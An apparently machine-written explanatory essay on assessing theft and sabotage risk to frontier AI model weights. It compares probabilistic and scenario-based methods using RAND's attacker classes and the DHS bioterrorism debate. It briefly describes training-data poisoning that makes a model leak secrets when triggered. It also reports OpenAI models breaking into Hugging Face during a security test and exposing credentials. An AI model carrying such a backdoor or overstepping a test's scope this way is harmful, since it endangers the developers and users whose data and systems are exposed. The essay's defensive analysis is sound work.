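# Quantitative and scenario-based security risk assessment for frontier AI model weights

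## What is being protected, and two ways to assess the risk

A security risk assessment is a structured judgement of how badly an attack could hurt an organisation and how well its defences would hold. For companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their time, the main asset is the model weights. Possible attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services. They choose their methods, study the defences and change course when something fails. Analysts disagree about whether attackers' actions can be given useful probabilities. Quantitative assessors try to estimate those probabilities, while scenario-based assessors work through particular attacks and judge whether the defences would stop them.

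### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Much of this field's vocabulary comes from that report.

Model weights take a great deal of money and work to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wanted to reproduce the weights would also need the training data and the developer's improvements to the method. Someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that determines how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated the cost of running a model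 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, $1 million buys about 200 billion tokens. Many people inside a company know the architecture, an engineer could memorize it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but theft is worthwhile because running a model costs so much less than making one.

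Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A developer can cancel a stolen password or patch a flaw in its software, but it can't delete a file from someone else's machines, and after one upload to a public file-sharing network, nobody can count the copies. Releasing a better model doesn't help either, since the old one stays as capable as it was.

The developer also loses control over how the model is used. While it serves the model from its own computers, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this once a thief runs the model on private hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves. Someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards by training the model further. The defender does have one advantage, the size of the weights.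 Terabytes take time to move, so a developer that watches or limits outgoing traffic has a chance of catching the transfer.

### Training infrastructure

Training infrastructure is a wider target than the weights. It includes the clusters, code, data stores, accounts and staff access that a developer uses to train and store a model. An intruder there may only be trying to reach the weights, but the infrastructure also exposes the developer to two other harms, which an assessment limited to the weight files will miss.

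*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares theft of code and methods with theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a thief who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they train. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have improved any large language model it was able to train. Methods are also harder to guard, because some can be explained in a short conversation and defenders can't rely on large file size to hinder theft. The paper had to add six attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the target) that were not in the earlier work on weights, including coaxing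 secrets out of staff.

The other harm is sabotage. An attacker who can modify the training data or code can influence what the model becomes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned training data that leads a finished model to gather or send out secrets when someone triggers it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of altered weights. The 2024 RAND report leaves out data poisoning because it is unlikely to be part of a weight theft. That is a reasonable limit on scope, but it means that a good rating under the RAND scheme reflects protection against theft and gives a developer little evidence about whether someone could tamper with a training run.

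### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts commonly break risk into three parts. Threat is the prospect that someone with the means and the motive will attack. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds against the defences as they stand. Consequence is the harm that follows if it does. Where all three have numbers, the usual way to combine them is to multiply:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

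Vulnerability, the middle term, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it is attempted. Threat, the first term, depends on other people's intentions, and the two schools disagree mostly about whether an assessor can know them. The two terms are also hard to estimate separately, because a change in vulnerability can change the threat. An attacker who learns that one route is weak will be more likely to take it.

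### Probabilistic and scenario-based assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) grew up in engineering, and above all around nuclear reactors, where records of failed pumps and valves give analysts something to count. It asks three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows? The analyst lists the possible failures, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them into a measure of risk. Applied to a stolen administrator account, with invented figures, it might run like this:

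An analyst estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone steals an administrator's account this year, a 20 per cent chance that the thief then steals the weights, and a loss of $5 billion if both happen. The expected loss is $100 million a year, which the developer can compare with the price of better login protection.

Scenario-based assessment describes specific attacks and asks whether the defences would stop them, without needing a probability that each attack occurs. With the same account:

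An analyst assumes that an attacker has an administrator's account, then checks whether the account can read the weights, whether copying them requires a second person's approval, and whether anything would stop a transfer of several terabytes. If that account alone is enough to steal the weights, the developer has a vulnerability to fix, regardless of how likely the account is to be stolen.

The two methods overlap a good deal. Both require listing attacks and working out what an intruder could do with the account. PRA also needs the 10 per cent threat figure, or something like it. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody had a sound basis for such figures where the attacker is deliberate and inventive. Scenario analysis leaves out the threat term and keeps the other two.

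Without probabilities, scenarios don't rank vulnerabilities by likelihood. A developer with twenty vulnerabilities and money to fix five will probably rank them on a hunch about which attacks are likely, which is an unwritten probability. In PRA, analysts write that probability down. If a second analyst thinks it is closer to 1 per cent than 10, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and both can see exactly where they disagree. But neither can account for an attack that is missing from the list.

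### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

A scenario needs a specific attacker, since "a hacker" is too vague to test a defence against. RAND therefore defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions slightly. The resources listed are upper limits, so each class includes any operation roughly comparable to its description or weaker.

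| Class of operation | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OC1**: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure and no access to the organisation | **SL1**: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| **OC2**: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal cyber infrastructure but no access to the organisation | **SL2**: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, where the attack is untargeted or takes moderate effort |
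| **OC3**: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major attack infrastructure but no access to the organisation. Also insiders, who have far fewer resources and less expertise but significant access | **SL3**: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| **OC4**: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | **SL4**: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
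| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise in such fields is years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion; state-level infrastructure and access that took decades to build, plus the state resources of OC4 | **SL5**: one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

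The classes describe operations, and one group can mount operations of several classes. A low-priority operation by a capable hacking group counts as OC2. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states care about most. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so stopping OC2 operations is weak evidence that a defence would stop OC3 operations.

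Each security level assumes a particular class of attacker. SL3 means that the system would probably stop an OC3 operation. It does not indicate whether such an operation will occur or how the system would fare against OC4. In the formula above, a level roughly describes vulnerability with the threat held fixed. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The chance of a successful attack can also vary widely between attacker classes. According to RAND's press release for the report (2024), an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine learning software, while the most sophisticated state has a more than 80 per cent chance.

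The table defines each level by an outcome. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures that the experts it consulted considered the minimum for achieving that outcome. The SL1 list is mostly ordinary good practice on a commercial cloud. SL3 restricts staff to software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

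Implementing all the measures listed for a security level does not guarantee reaching that level, and the lists are less reliable at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The cautious wording of SL5 ("plausibly") is presumably due in part to that disagreement.

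The scales are also useful to quantitative assessors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases each model of AI-assisted crime on an attacker of a stated class, for instance an OC1 amateur with up to $1,000 who tries email fraud, or an OC3 syndicate that targets banks. Fixing the class first makes the later probabilities easier to interpret, since an estimate for "an attacker" in general would average over amateurs and intelligence services.

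### The public record of leaks and thefts

Past incidents provide little basis for estimating the probability of an attack. By 2024, RAND had identified at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although other kinds of security breach were known.

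Both counts can be right, because weights can leak without being stolen from the developer. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone with a copy put it on the internet. In Mistral's case, an employee of an early customer leaked the model. Both leaks broke the terms under which the files had been shared. Theft in the narrower sense means that an attacker takes the weights out of systems the developer is trying to protect, and there was no confirmed public example of that.

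No confirmed case appears to have become public since, as of early October 2026, though some incidents this year came close. In September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) warned that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It copies capabilities but not the weight files, so it isn't weight theft as defined here. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its scope extends to mimicry of a model's weights, and an assessor who follows RAND's list should decide early whether a distilled copy counts as a loss. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security test, and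 the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

The short list understates how often theft occurs. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim learns of the theft only if a log or an informant reveals it. A company that finds out may keep it quiet. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected operations will therefore be too low, especially for the strongest attackers.

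An empty public record is weak evidence that no thefts have happened if thefts rarely become public. If *n* thefts have taken place and each independently has a chance *v* of becoming public, the chance that none is publicly known is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With three thefts and *v* at 10 per cent, this is about 73 per cent, so an empty record is likely even after three thefts. With *v* at 90 per cent, it is one in a thousand, so an empty record would be good evidence that three thefts had not happened.

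Nobody knows *v*, but it surely differs between attackers. An amateur who posts the weights online or a gang that demands a ransom for them reveals the theft, while an intelligence service that wants to run the model in private has good reason to hide it. The record is therefore some evidence that amateurs and extortionists have not been taking frontier weights, but almost no evidence about whether OC4 and OC5 operations have.

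## When a probability of attack can be trusted

Analysts can't tell from the public record how likely an intelligence service is to target a developer's weights this year, so any estimate has to come mainly from expert judgement. In the 2000s, the US government collected such judgements on a large scale to assess terrorism, and risk analysts argued for years about whether the resulting numbers were useful. Most of the argument concerned the first term of the formula risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence. Some of the criticism also applies to the second term, which scenario-based assessors have to judge too.

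### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of bioterrorism, intended to guide spending on biodefence. The main product was a ranking of 28 disease agents, including anthrax, by expected deaths. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains the method, which DHS borrowed from reactor safety. Analysts built an event tree, a branching diagram in which each path is one possible course of events. Its 17 stages ran from a group's decision to attack through to detection. Experts supplied probabilities for every branch, including terrorists' choices of target, agent and way of spreading it. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with an estimate of the deaths at the end. The tree allowed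 as many as 350 million paths for a single agent.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised DHS's work for statistical mistakes and for models more detailed than the data could support, but the longer dispute was about how DHS treated terrorists' choices. DHS had assigned probabilities to them much as an engineer does to the failure of a valve. In a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, the council's committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would derive the likely choice from what the attackers want, what they can do and what they know about the defences.

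Five members of the committee also objected to multiplying the probabilities. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) imagined applying the method before September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing airliners, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a fair warning against reading one line of the output on its own, but it is a weaker objection to the tree as a whole, because splitting an attack into variants makes each one less likely without changing the total. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack and 50 targets are equally attractive, each target gets 0.2 per cent, and the 50 lines still add up to 10 per cent.

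DHS replied that the intelligence analysts who gave the probabilities had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions and allowed for them in their answers. It also objected that the committee's proposed replacements assumed an attacker who knows which choices will do the most harm, which the government itself could not always predict after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS said nobody had data on those. I think this objection is good, and a similar one applies to weight theft. An analyst who derives an intruder's choice from the intruder's aims has to guess whether the intruder wants to run the model in secret, sell it or embarrass the developer.

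DHS added that a simpler scoring method, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. That is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the details of the software, but both methods could still be wrong about terrorists.

### The case for assigning a probability

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues answered the committee at length in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment, but their argument deserves to be judged on its merits.

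Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a measure of someone's degree of belief, given what that person knows. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent is stating a degree of belief, not claiming that one year in ten contains an attack. They argue that probabilities about terrorists depend on present knowledge in the same way as probabilities about cooling pumps. Because attackers adapt, the analyst makes a baseline estimate from the present defences, motives and capabilities, then revises it when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to know whether an attacker has noticed such a change, so they suggest showing decision-makers the revised figures beside the baseline ones.

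Their practical argument is that a government or an AI developer has to choose between defences that address different attacks, and expected loss puts those defences on one scale. Experts find it hard to give absolute probabilities, but easier to give rankings and ratios. An expert may have no idea how likely nuclear terrorism is in the next ten years, yet still judge a bomb that scatters radioactive material from a hospital more likely than an improvised nuclear weapon, because it is technically easier.

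They also point out that words express probability poorly. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent's colleagues had all approved the phrase, yet when he asked what odds they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

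The Kent story is strong evidence that numbers convey likelihood more clearly than phrases, but it doesn't show that the numbers were accurate. No attack came in 1951, yet a single outcome can't show whether 65 per cent was too high. Most probabilities in a security assessment are similarly hard to check because they concern events that will happen once or never.

### Rankings that change the attack

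Gerald Brown, who had sat on the National Research Council committee, and Louis Anthony Cox disputed the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for pumps, because an attacker, unlike a pump, can read the risk assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives small examples in which the attacker does so.

Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacker won't carry out whichever attacks the experts put at the top, and better experts wouldn't change this.

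If an attacker doesn't know which attack would work, they may choose the one that the defender's assessment ranks as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack would then happen even if the defender had ranked the attacks at random, so a correct prediction in this case is not evidence of expertise.

Both examples assume that the attacker knows the assessment, which a developer can keep secret. The resulting defences are harder to hide, because staff, contractors and former employees know many of them and an intruder can discover others by probing.

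The middle term of the formula, the probability of success given an attack, depends partly on the attacker's patience, because an attacker who can wait will strike only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intrusion into a training cluster has an 80 per cent chance of success on the one day in twenty when a serious software flaw is waiting for a fix, and a 5 per cent chance on other days. An intruder who attacks on a random day succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, while one who waits for a flaw succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The system is the same in both cases, so an assessor cannot say how vulnerable it is without specifying who is attacking and how long they can wait.

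### Two attacks and one budget

Brown and Cox's main example doesn't require the attacker to see the assessment. An attacker who cares only about success has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget preparing for one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or divide the budget between the two, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000.

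A defender who reasons from the known probabilities will predict B and put the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and can't find out the same about A. There is a 60 per cent chance that B will work, in which case the attacker chooses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

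Defend B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Split the budget: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives, even though the defender's estimates of 30 and 60 per cent were correct. The defender made the mistake of using its own information to predict the attacker's choice.

What the attacker can learn determines the probability of each attack. Brown and Cox list three possible pairs of probabilities. The expected deaths in the table follow from their assumptions.

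| What the attacker can learn before choosing | P(attack A) | P(attack B) | Expected deaths, defending B only | Expected deaths, splitting the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will succeed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will each succeed (choosing A if both will) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

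(A sentence after their list gives the possible probabilities of attack A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1. The listed pairs show that the 1 should be a 0.)

A defender can rely on a predicted choice when nothing the attacker might plausibly learn would change it. In the top row, the attacker's research can shift the odds only a little, say B to 40 or 80 per cent and A to 25 or 35, so B is still the better choice whatever the attacker learns. The defender's prediction is therefore right, and defending only B is the best policy.

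In weight security, the attacker can often learn a great deal. Suppose A is bribing an engineer and B is an exploit against the software that runs the model. If that software is openly available, the attacker can install a copy and test the exploit in private until it works, whereas testing a bribe means approaching someone who may report it. This case resembles the middle row, where the obvious prediction leads to the wrong defence.

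The attacker's research also changes the middle term of the formula, the success rate given an attack. For B, this rises from 60 per cent to 100 per cent, because the attacker now tries B only when it will work. Brown and Cox describe the bottom row as the lowest risk for the defender, because an attacker who finds that neither attack would work does not attack, and the chance of an attack falls to 72 per cent. I don't think "lowest risk" is right. All of those attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the attacker learns nothing.

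The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a more general version of the same conclusion. Threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on each other when an opponent is intelligent, so an analyst can't estimate them separately and multiply. The chance of a successful attack always equals the chance of an attack times the chance of success given that attack. The error arises when a developer strengthens one defence, lowers the chance of success to match and leaves P(attack) unchanged on every route. The calculation then counts thefts as prevented when they may only have moved elsewhere. It can also understate the defence's benefit by leaving out attackers who see it and give up.

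### Success rates that mix attackers

Brown and Cox use invented data on two attack types and two groups of attackers to show that even a large set of past attacks can mislead a defender.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

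Each group of attackers succeeds roughly twice as often with B as with A. A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly been using it. A defender who sees only the overall rates will conclude that A is about four times as dangerous as B and strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push the elite attackers towards B, their success rate rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

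An assessor could easily make the same mistake with a developer's intrusion logs. Estimating OC2 and OC4 operations separately prevents it, which is one of the better arguments for RAND's operational capacity classes.

Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods built on toy examples would scale up to real terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right that a single case where the formula misleads would refute the claim that it is a sound guide to spending. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice, and neither side had a record of real allocations to settle that.

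They also cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which they said experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what nations and leaders would do. This is evidence against trusting a bare P(attack) for a hostile state, but it has much less bearing on whether an engineer can judge if a stolen account would give an attacker access to a particular storage system.

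### The 2011 advice on nuclear weapons sites

While this argument was going on, Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which guards US nuclear weapons and the material for making them, to ask the National Academies for advice on its security, and in particular on whether PRA was applicable. Security costs had been rising at an unsustainable rate since the attacks of September 2001, and more precise risk figures might have shown where to save money.

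The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security for the weapons complex "at this time". The main reason was that there was no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies an attacker might use or the probabilities that they would succeed. This objection applies to more than P(attack), since it also covers the list of possible attacks and their success rates. The words "at this time" leave open the possibility of using PRA if someone finds such a basis.

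The committee still recommended some techniques traditionally associated with PRA. The public version of its report names only one, an analysis of the security system, which means working out how the parts of a defence depend on each other. (The full report is exempt from public release.) The National Research Council called this a "total systems approach" and noted that engineers commonly begin a risk assessment of a complex technology this way. The committee wanted it combined with good security practice and creative scenario generation, and it advised sites to keep track of what an adversary could find out about them.

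An AI developer can do the same kind of analysis before it has any probabilities of attack. Suppose a thief must defeat both an approval system and a limit on outgoing data to copy the weights, and each control fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail 1 per cent of the time. If the same administrator's account can switch off both, the thief needs only that account, and the second control adds almost no protection. The illustrative percentages show how much this shared dependence matters, but an engineer can find it from a diagram without them.

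### Attacks that are not on the list

The committee's complaint about defining attack strategies points to a problem that better probabilities can't fix. PRA produces a total by adding up scenarios, and an analyst can add up only the scenarios on the list:

Total risk = risk from listed scenarios + risk from unlisted scenarios

Even if every listed figure is correct, their sum leaves out attacks that are not on the list. According to the National Academies, the bioterrorism assessment considered no attack that used more than one agent, although nothing stops a group from releasing two. The branches at each stage of its event tree divided all the probability among the listed outcomes, so any unlisted attack had in effect a probability of zero. DHS then scaled the results so that the average risks of the 28 agents summed to 1. Readers could see how the agents ranked but could not recover how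 large the risk was.

In an invented example, a developer lists ten ways of stealing its model weights and gives each a 1 per cent chance a year, for a total of about 10 per cent. A route that nobody has thought of has a further 3 per cent chance, so the true total is about 13 per cent. The developer then spends heavily and cuts the likelihood of every listed route to a tenth of what it was. Its estimate of the total falls by 90 per cent, from 10 to 1, but the true total falls by only about 70 per cent, from 13 to 4. This assumes that no thwarted attacker looks for another way in. If many do, the reduction could be much smaller.

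Reactor analysts also miss possible failures, but fixing known faults doesn't make an overlooked one more likely to occur, and years of operation may reveal it. Attackers, however, search for overlooked routes, and those who find a good one have a strong reason to keep it secret.

One remedy is to add an entry for "everything else" to the list of attacks. This avoids treating unlisted attacks as impossible, but the analyst has little to base the figure on beyond how often past intruders or testers got in by an unlisted route. Scenario-based assessment can also miss attacks, but a finding that one administrator's account is enough to copy the weights remains true however many others were missed, whereas those omissions can make an estimate of total risk, or of the percentage by which it has been reduced, wrong.

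### Does leaving out the number hide the judgement?

Defenders of PRA reasonably reply that a developer dividing its budget without written probabilities is still acting on unwritten ones, and that leaving them unwritten only protects it from criticism. The Kent episode shows that people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different odds by it. The National Research Council committee itself accepted that any analysis is only an input to a decision, and that the decision-maker must still make a subjective judgement.

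The reply is right that spending reveals a judgement. It is wrong if it means that every decision depends on a specific probability. Take the stolen administrator's account again, with a 20 per cent chance that the thief goes on to take the weights and a loss of $5 billion if that happens. Suppose a control that would block this last step costs $5 million a year. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a stolen account is above:

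$5 million ÷ (0.2 × $5 billion) = 0.5 per cent

If one analyst puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, both should still buy the control, because both estimates are above the threshold of half a per cent. The developer can state its judgement openly ("we think the chance is above half a per cent") without defending a particular value. If the control cost $50 million, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the disagreement would matter. The decision-maker should then see both figures and the reasons for them. Averaging the two would give 5.5 per cent, just over the threshold, and the developer would spend $50 million based on an estimate that neither analyst believes.

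Like the formula, this calculation assumes that a thief who meets the new control gives up. If the thief tries another route instead, the control is worth less. But readers can see this assumption and dispute it, which is what the defenders of PRA wanted from numbers. I would therefore ask experts for their probabilities even where nobody can verify them, and record each expert's answer separately. The critics' examples show only that we shouldn't treat those answers as measurements of the attacker.

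### From nuclear sites to model weights

The committee's 2011 advice covers cyber security only where it affects the physical security of weapons and nuclear material. It leaves out the protection of classified information and documents, which would have been the closest counterpart to protecting model weights. The advice therefore applies to AI companies only to the extent that its reasons do.

In some respects, these objections apply more strongly to model weights. A thief can copy weights remotely and try several routes from another country with little risk of arrest. Software changes constantly, so a list of attack strategies goes out of date faster than a survey of fences and doors. Attackers can also rehearse on copies of commercial software, which gives them the private knowledge that caused the problem in Brown and Cox's main example. Because thefts can go unnoticed, the data defenders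 use to estimate success rates will omit some successful attacks.

The other large difference, which helps the quantitative assessor, is how often attacks occur. Armed attacks on nuclear weapons sites are so rare that they provide almost no data, whereas a large technology company presumably faces phishing emails and password guessing every day. A developer can use its logs to measure the early steps of an intrusion, such as how many employees give away a password and how long the security team takes to notice.

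Those frequencies mostly reflect attempts by weak attackers. If a log contained 10,000 amateur attempts and two state operations, and only the state operations succeeded, the overall success rate would be 0.02 per cent. The developer would look almost perfectly secure even though its weights had been stolen twice. Frequent attacks therefore make PRA more useful for weights than for warheads at the OC1 and OC2 end of RAND's scale, where many attempts are routine and untargeted. For OC4 and OC5 operations, the developer is in much the same position as the weapons sites, and possibly a worse one.

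### Sorting the questions

The National Research Council's 2010 review reported that some experts accept probabilistic modelling when the attack scenario is narrow enough, and cited a study of missile attacks on airliners as a possible case. It also noted that defenders can estimate success rates by having people act out attacks, as the military does, though the results may apply only to the scenario they acted out. The review quotes a 2009 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, which held that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never happened. The report also said that reliable work has to address "smaller, well-defined, testable pieces" of the problem.

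That is good advice for weight security, and following it means splitting a question into parts before answering it. The chance that someone steals an administrator's account this year combines bulk phishing, which a developer can count, with targeted operations by states, which it can't. The developer can test on its own systems how likely the thief is to then get the weights, once it has specified the thief's skill and starting access. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a probability of theft by that route, which is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two.

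A question can also change category. A new login system makes last year's phishing figures a poor guide, and a test result goes out of date when the attacker can learn something the testers didn't know.

| Kind of question | Examples from weight security | What an assessor can defend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Frequency data exist** | How many employees will give a password to a bulk phishing email next year? How often will an audit find someone who has changed jobs and can still read the weights? | A rate with a range around it, for as long as the staff, the systems and the mix of attackers stay much the same |
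| **A specified attack on a specified system** | Can an OC3 intruder with one administrator's account copy the weights without a second person's approval? If an intruder starts sending several terabytes out of the cluster, how likely is the security team to stop the transfer in time? | A yes or no, or a probability of success based on tests, together with the attacker's assumed skill, access, knowledge and patience |
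| **No defensible single number** | How likely is an intelligence service to mount an OC5 operation against the weights this year? What is the total chance that anyone steals the weights, by any route, in the next three years? | A range or a set of separate expert opinions with reasons, and a choice of defences that doesn't depend on one value being right |

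## Listing assets, attackers and attack scenarios

An assessor can test an attack only after someone has specified the attack and the system it targets. This takes five steps: state what the attacker must not achieve, find every copy of the weights and every path to them, choose which attackers to consider, combine individual techniques into complete attacks, and look for anything the list has missed.

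### Stating what the attacker must not achieve

A usable security goal names the outcome that would count as a failure, because an assessor can't test a goal as vague as "protect the weights". One testable goal is that nobody outside the company obtains a copy of the weights that they can run. Under this wording, an encrypted copy without its key doesn't count as a loss, and neither does a distilled imitation unless the developer adds it to the goal. A fragment of the weights is harder to classify. RAND left open whether an attacker could use only a portion, so a cautious developer would count a large fragment as a loss.

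The statement doesn't cover harms in which nobody copies the weights, such as an employee secretly running the model on the company's own machines for an outside client, or someone tampering with the training data. A developer that cares about these outcomes needs a separate statement for each, because different attacks lead to them. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic slows a thief who needs to move terabytes, but it doesn't hinder a saboteur who only needs to make a small change.

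### Finding every copy and every path

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The table lists examples of what an assessor might look for in each.

| Environment | Copies to look for | Paths to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Training** | Checkpoints (snapshots saved during a training run) and backups | Training code, cluster administrators, outside software that the cluster downloads |
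| **Research** on trained models | Copies for experiments and further training | Researchers' accounts and laptops, systems for testing models |
| **Internal deployment**, for the company's own use | Copies on the servers behind staff assistants and coding tools | Everyone who can give the model work, and whatever the model itself has permission to reach |
| **Public API**, the interface through which customers' software queries the model | Copies in each data centre that serves customers | Customers' queries, customers' own fine-tuning, the cloud provider |
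| **On-premises deployment**, where another organisation runs the model | The customer's copy and its backups | The customer's staff, network and suppliers |

The most important copies of the weights may be ones the security team doesn't know about. RAND mentions leftover checkpoints and researchers' copies that were meant to be temporary. It also gives cases from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. At Uber, attackers got user data from backups in a less secure environment. Better protection for the main database would not have helped in either case.

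Full copies of a frontier model should be easier to find than stray passwords because they are so large, although engineers often split the weights into many smaller files. For each copy, the assessor should record who can read it, who can grant that permission, where its backups go and when someone will delete it. The assessor should also look beyond the official list of permissions, because experts told RAND that even well-layered systems may give a few people "break glass" access, for emergencies or legal compliance, which bypasses most of the other controls.

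An assessor should also check any claim that a system is isolated. Many classified networks that are supposed to be disconnected from the internet run automatic tests for accidental connections. One of RAND's experts said that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

### Choosing the attackers

RAND's operational capacity classes specify an attacker's people, time and money. A scenario also needs to specify the attacker's aim, starting point and prior knowledge. Location can matter too. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government acting in secret. A company whose own government might seize its equipment or pressure its staff has a harder problem, and should write scenarios for that case.

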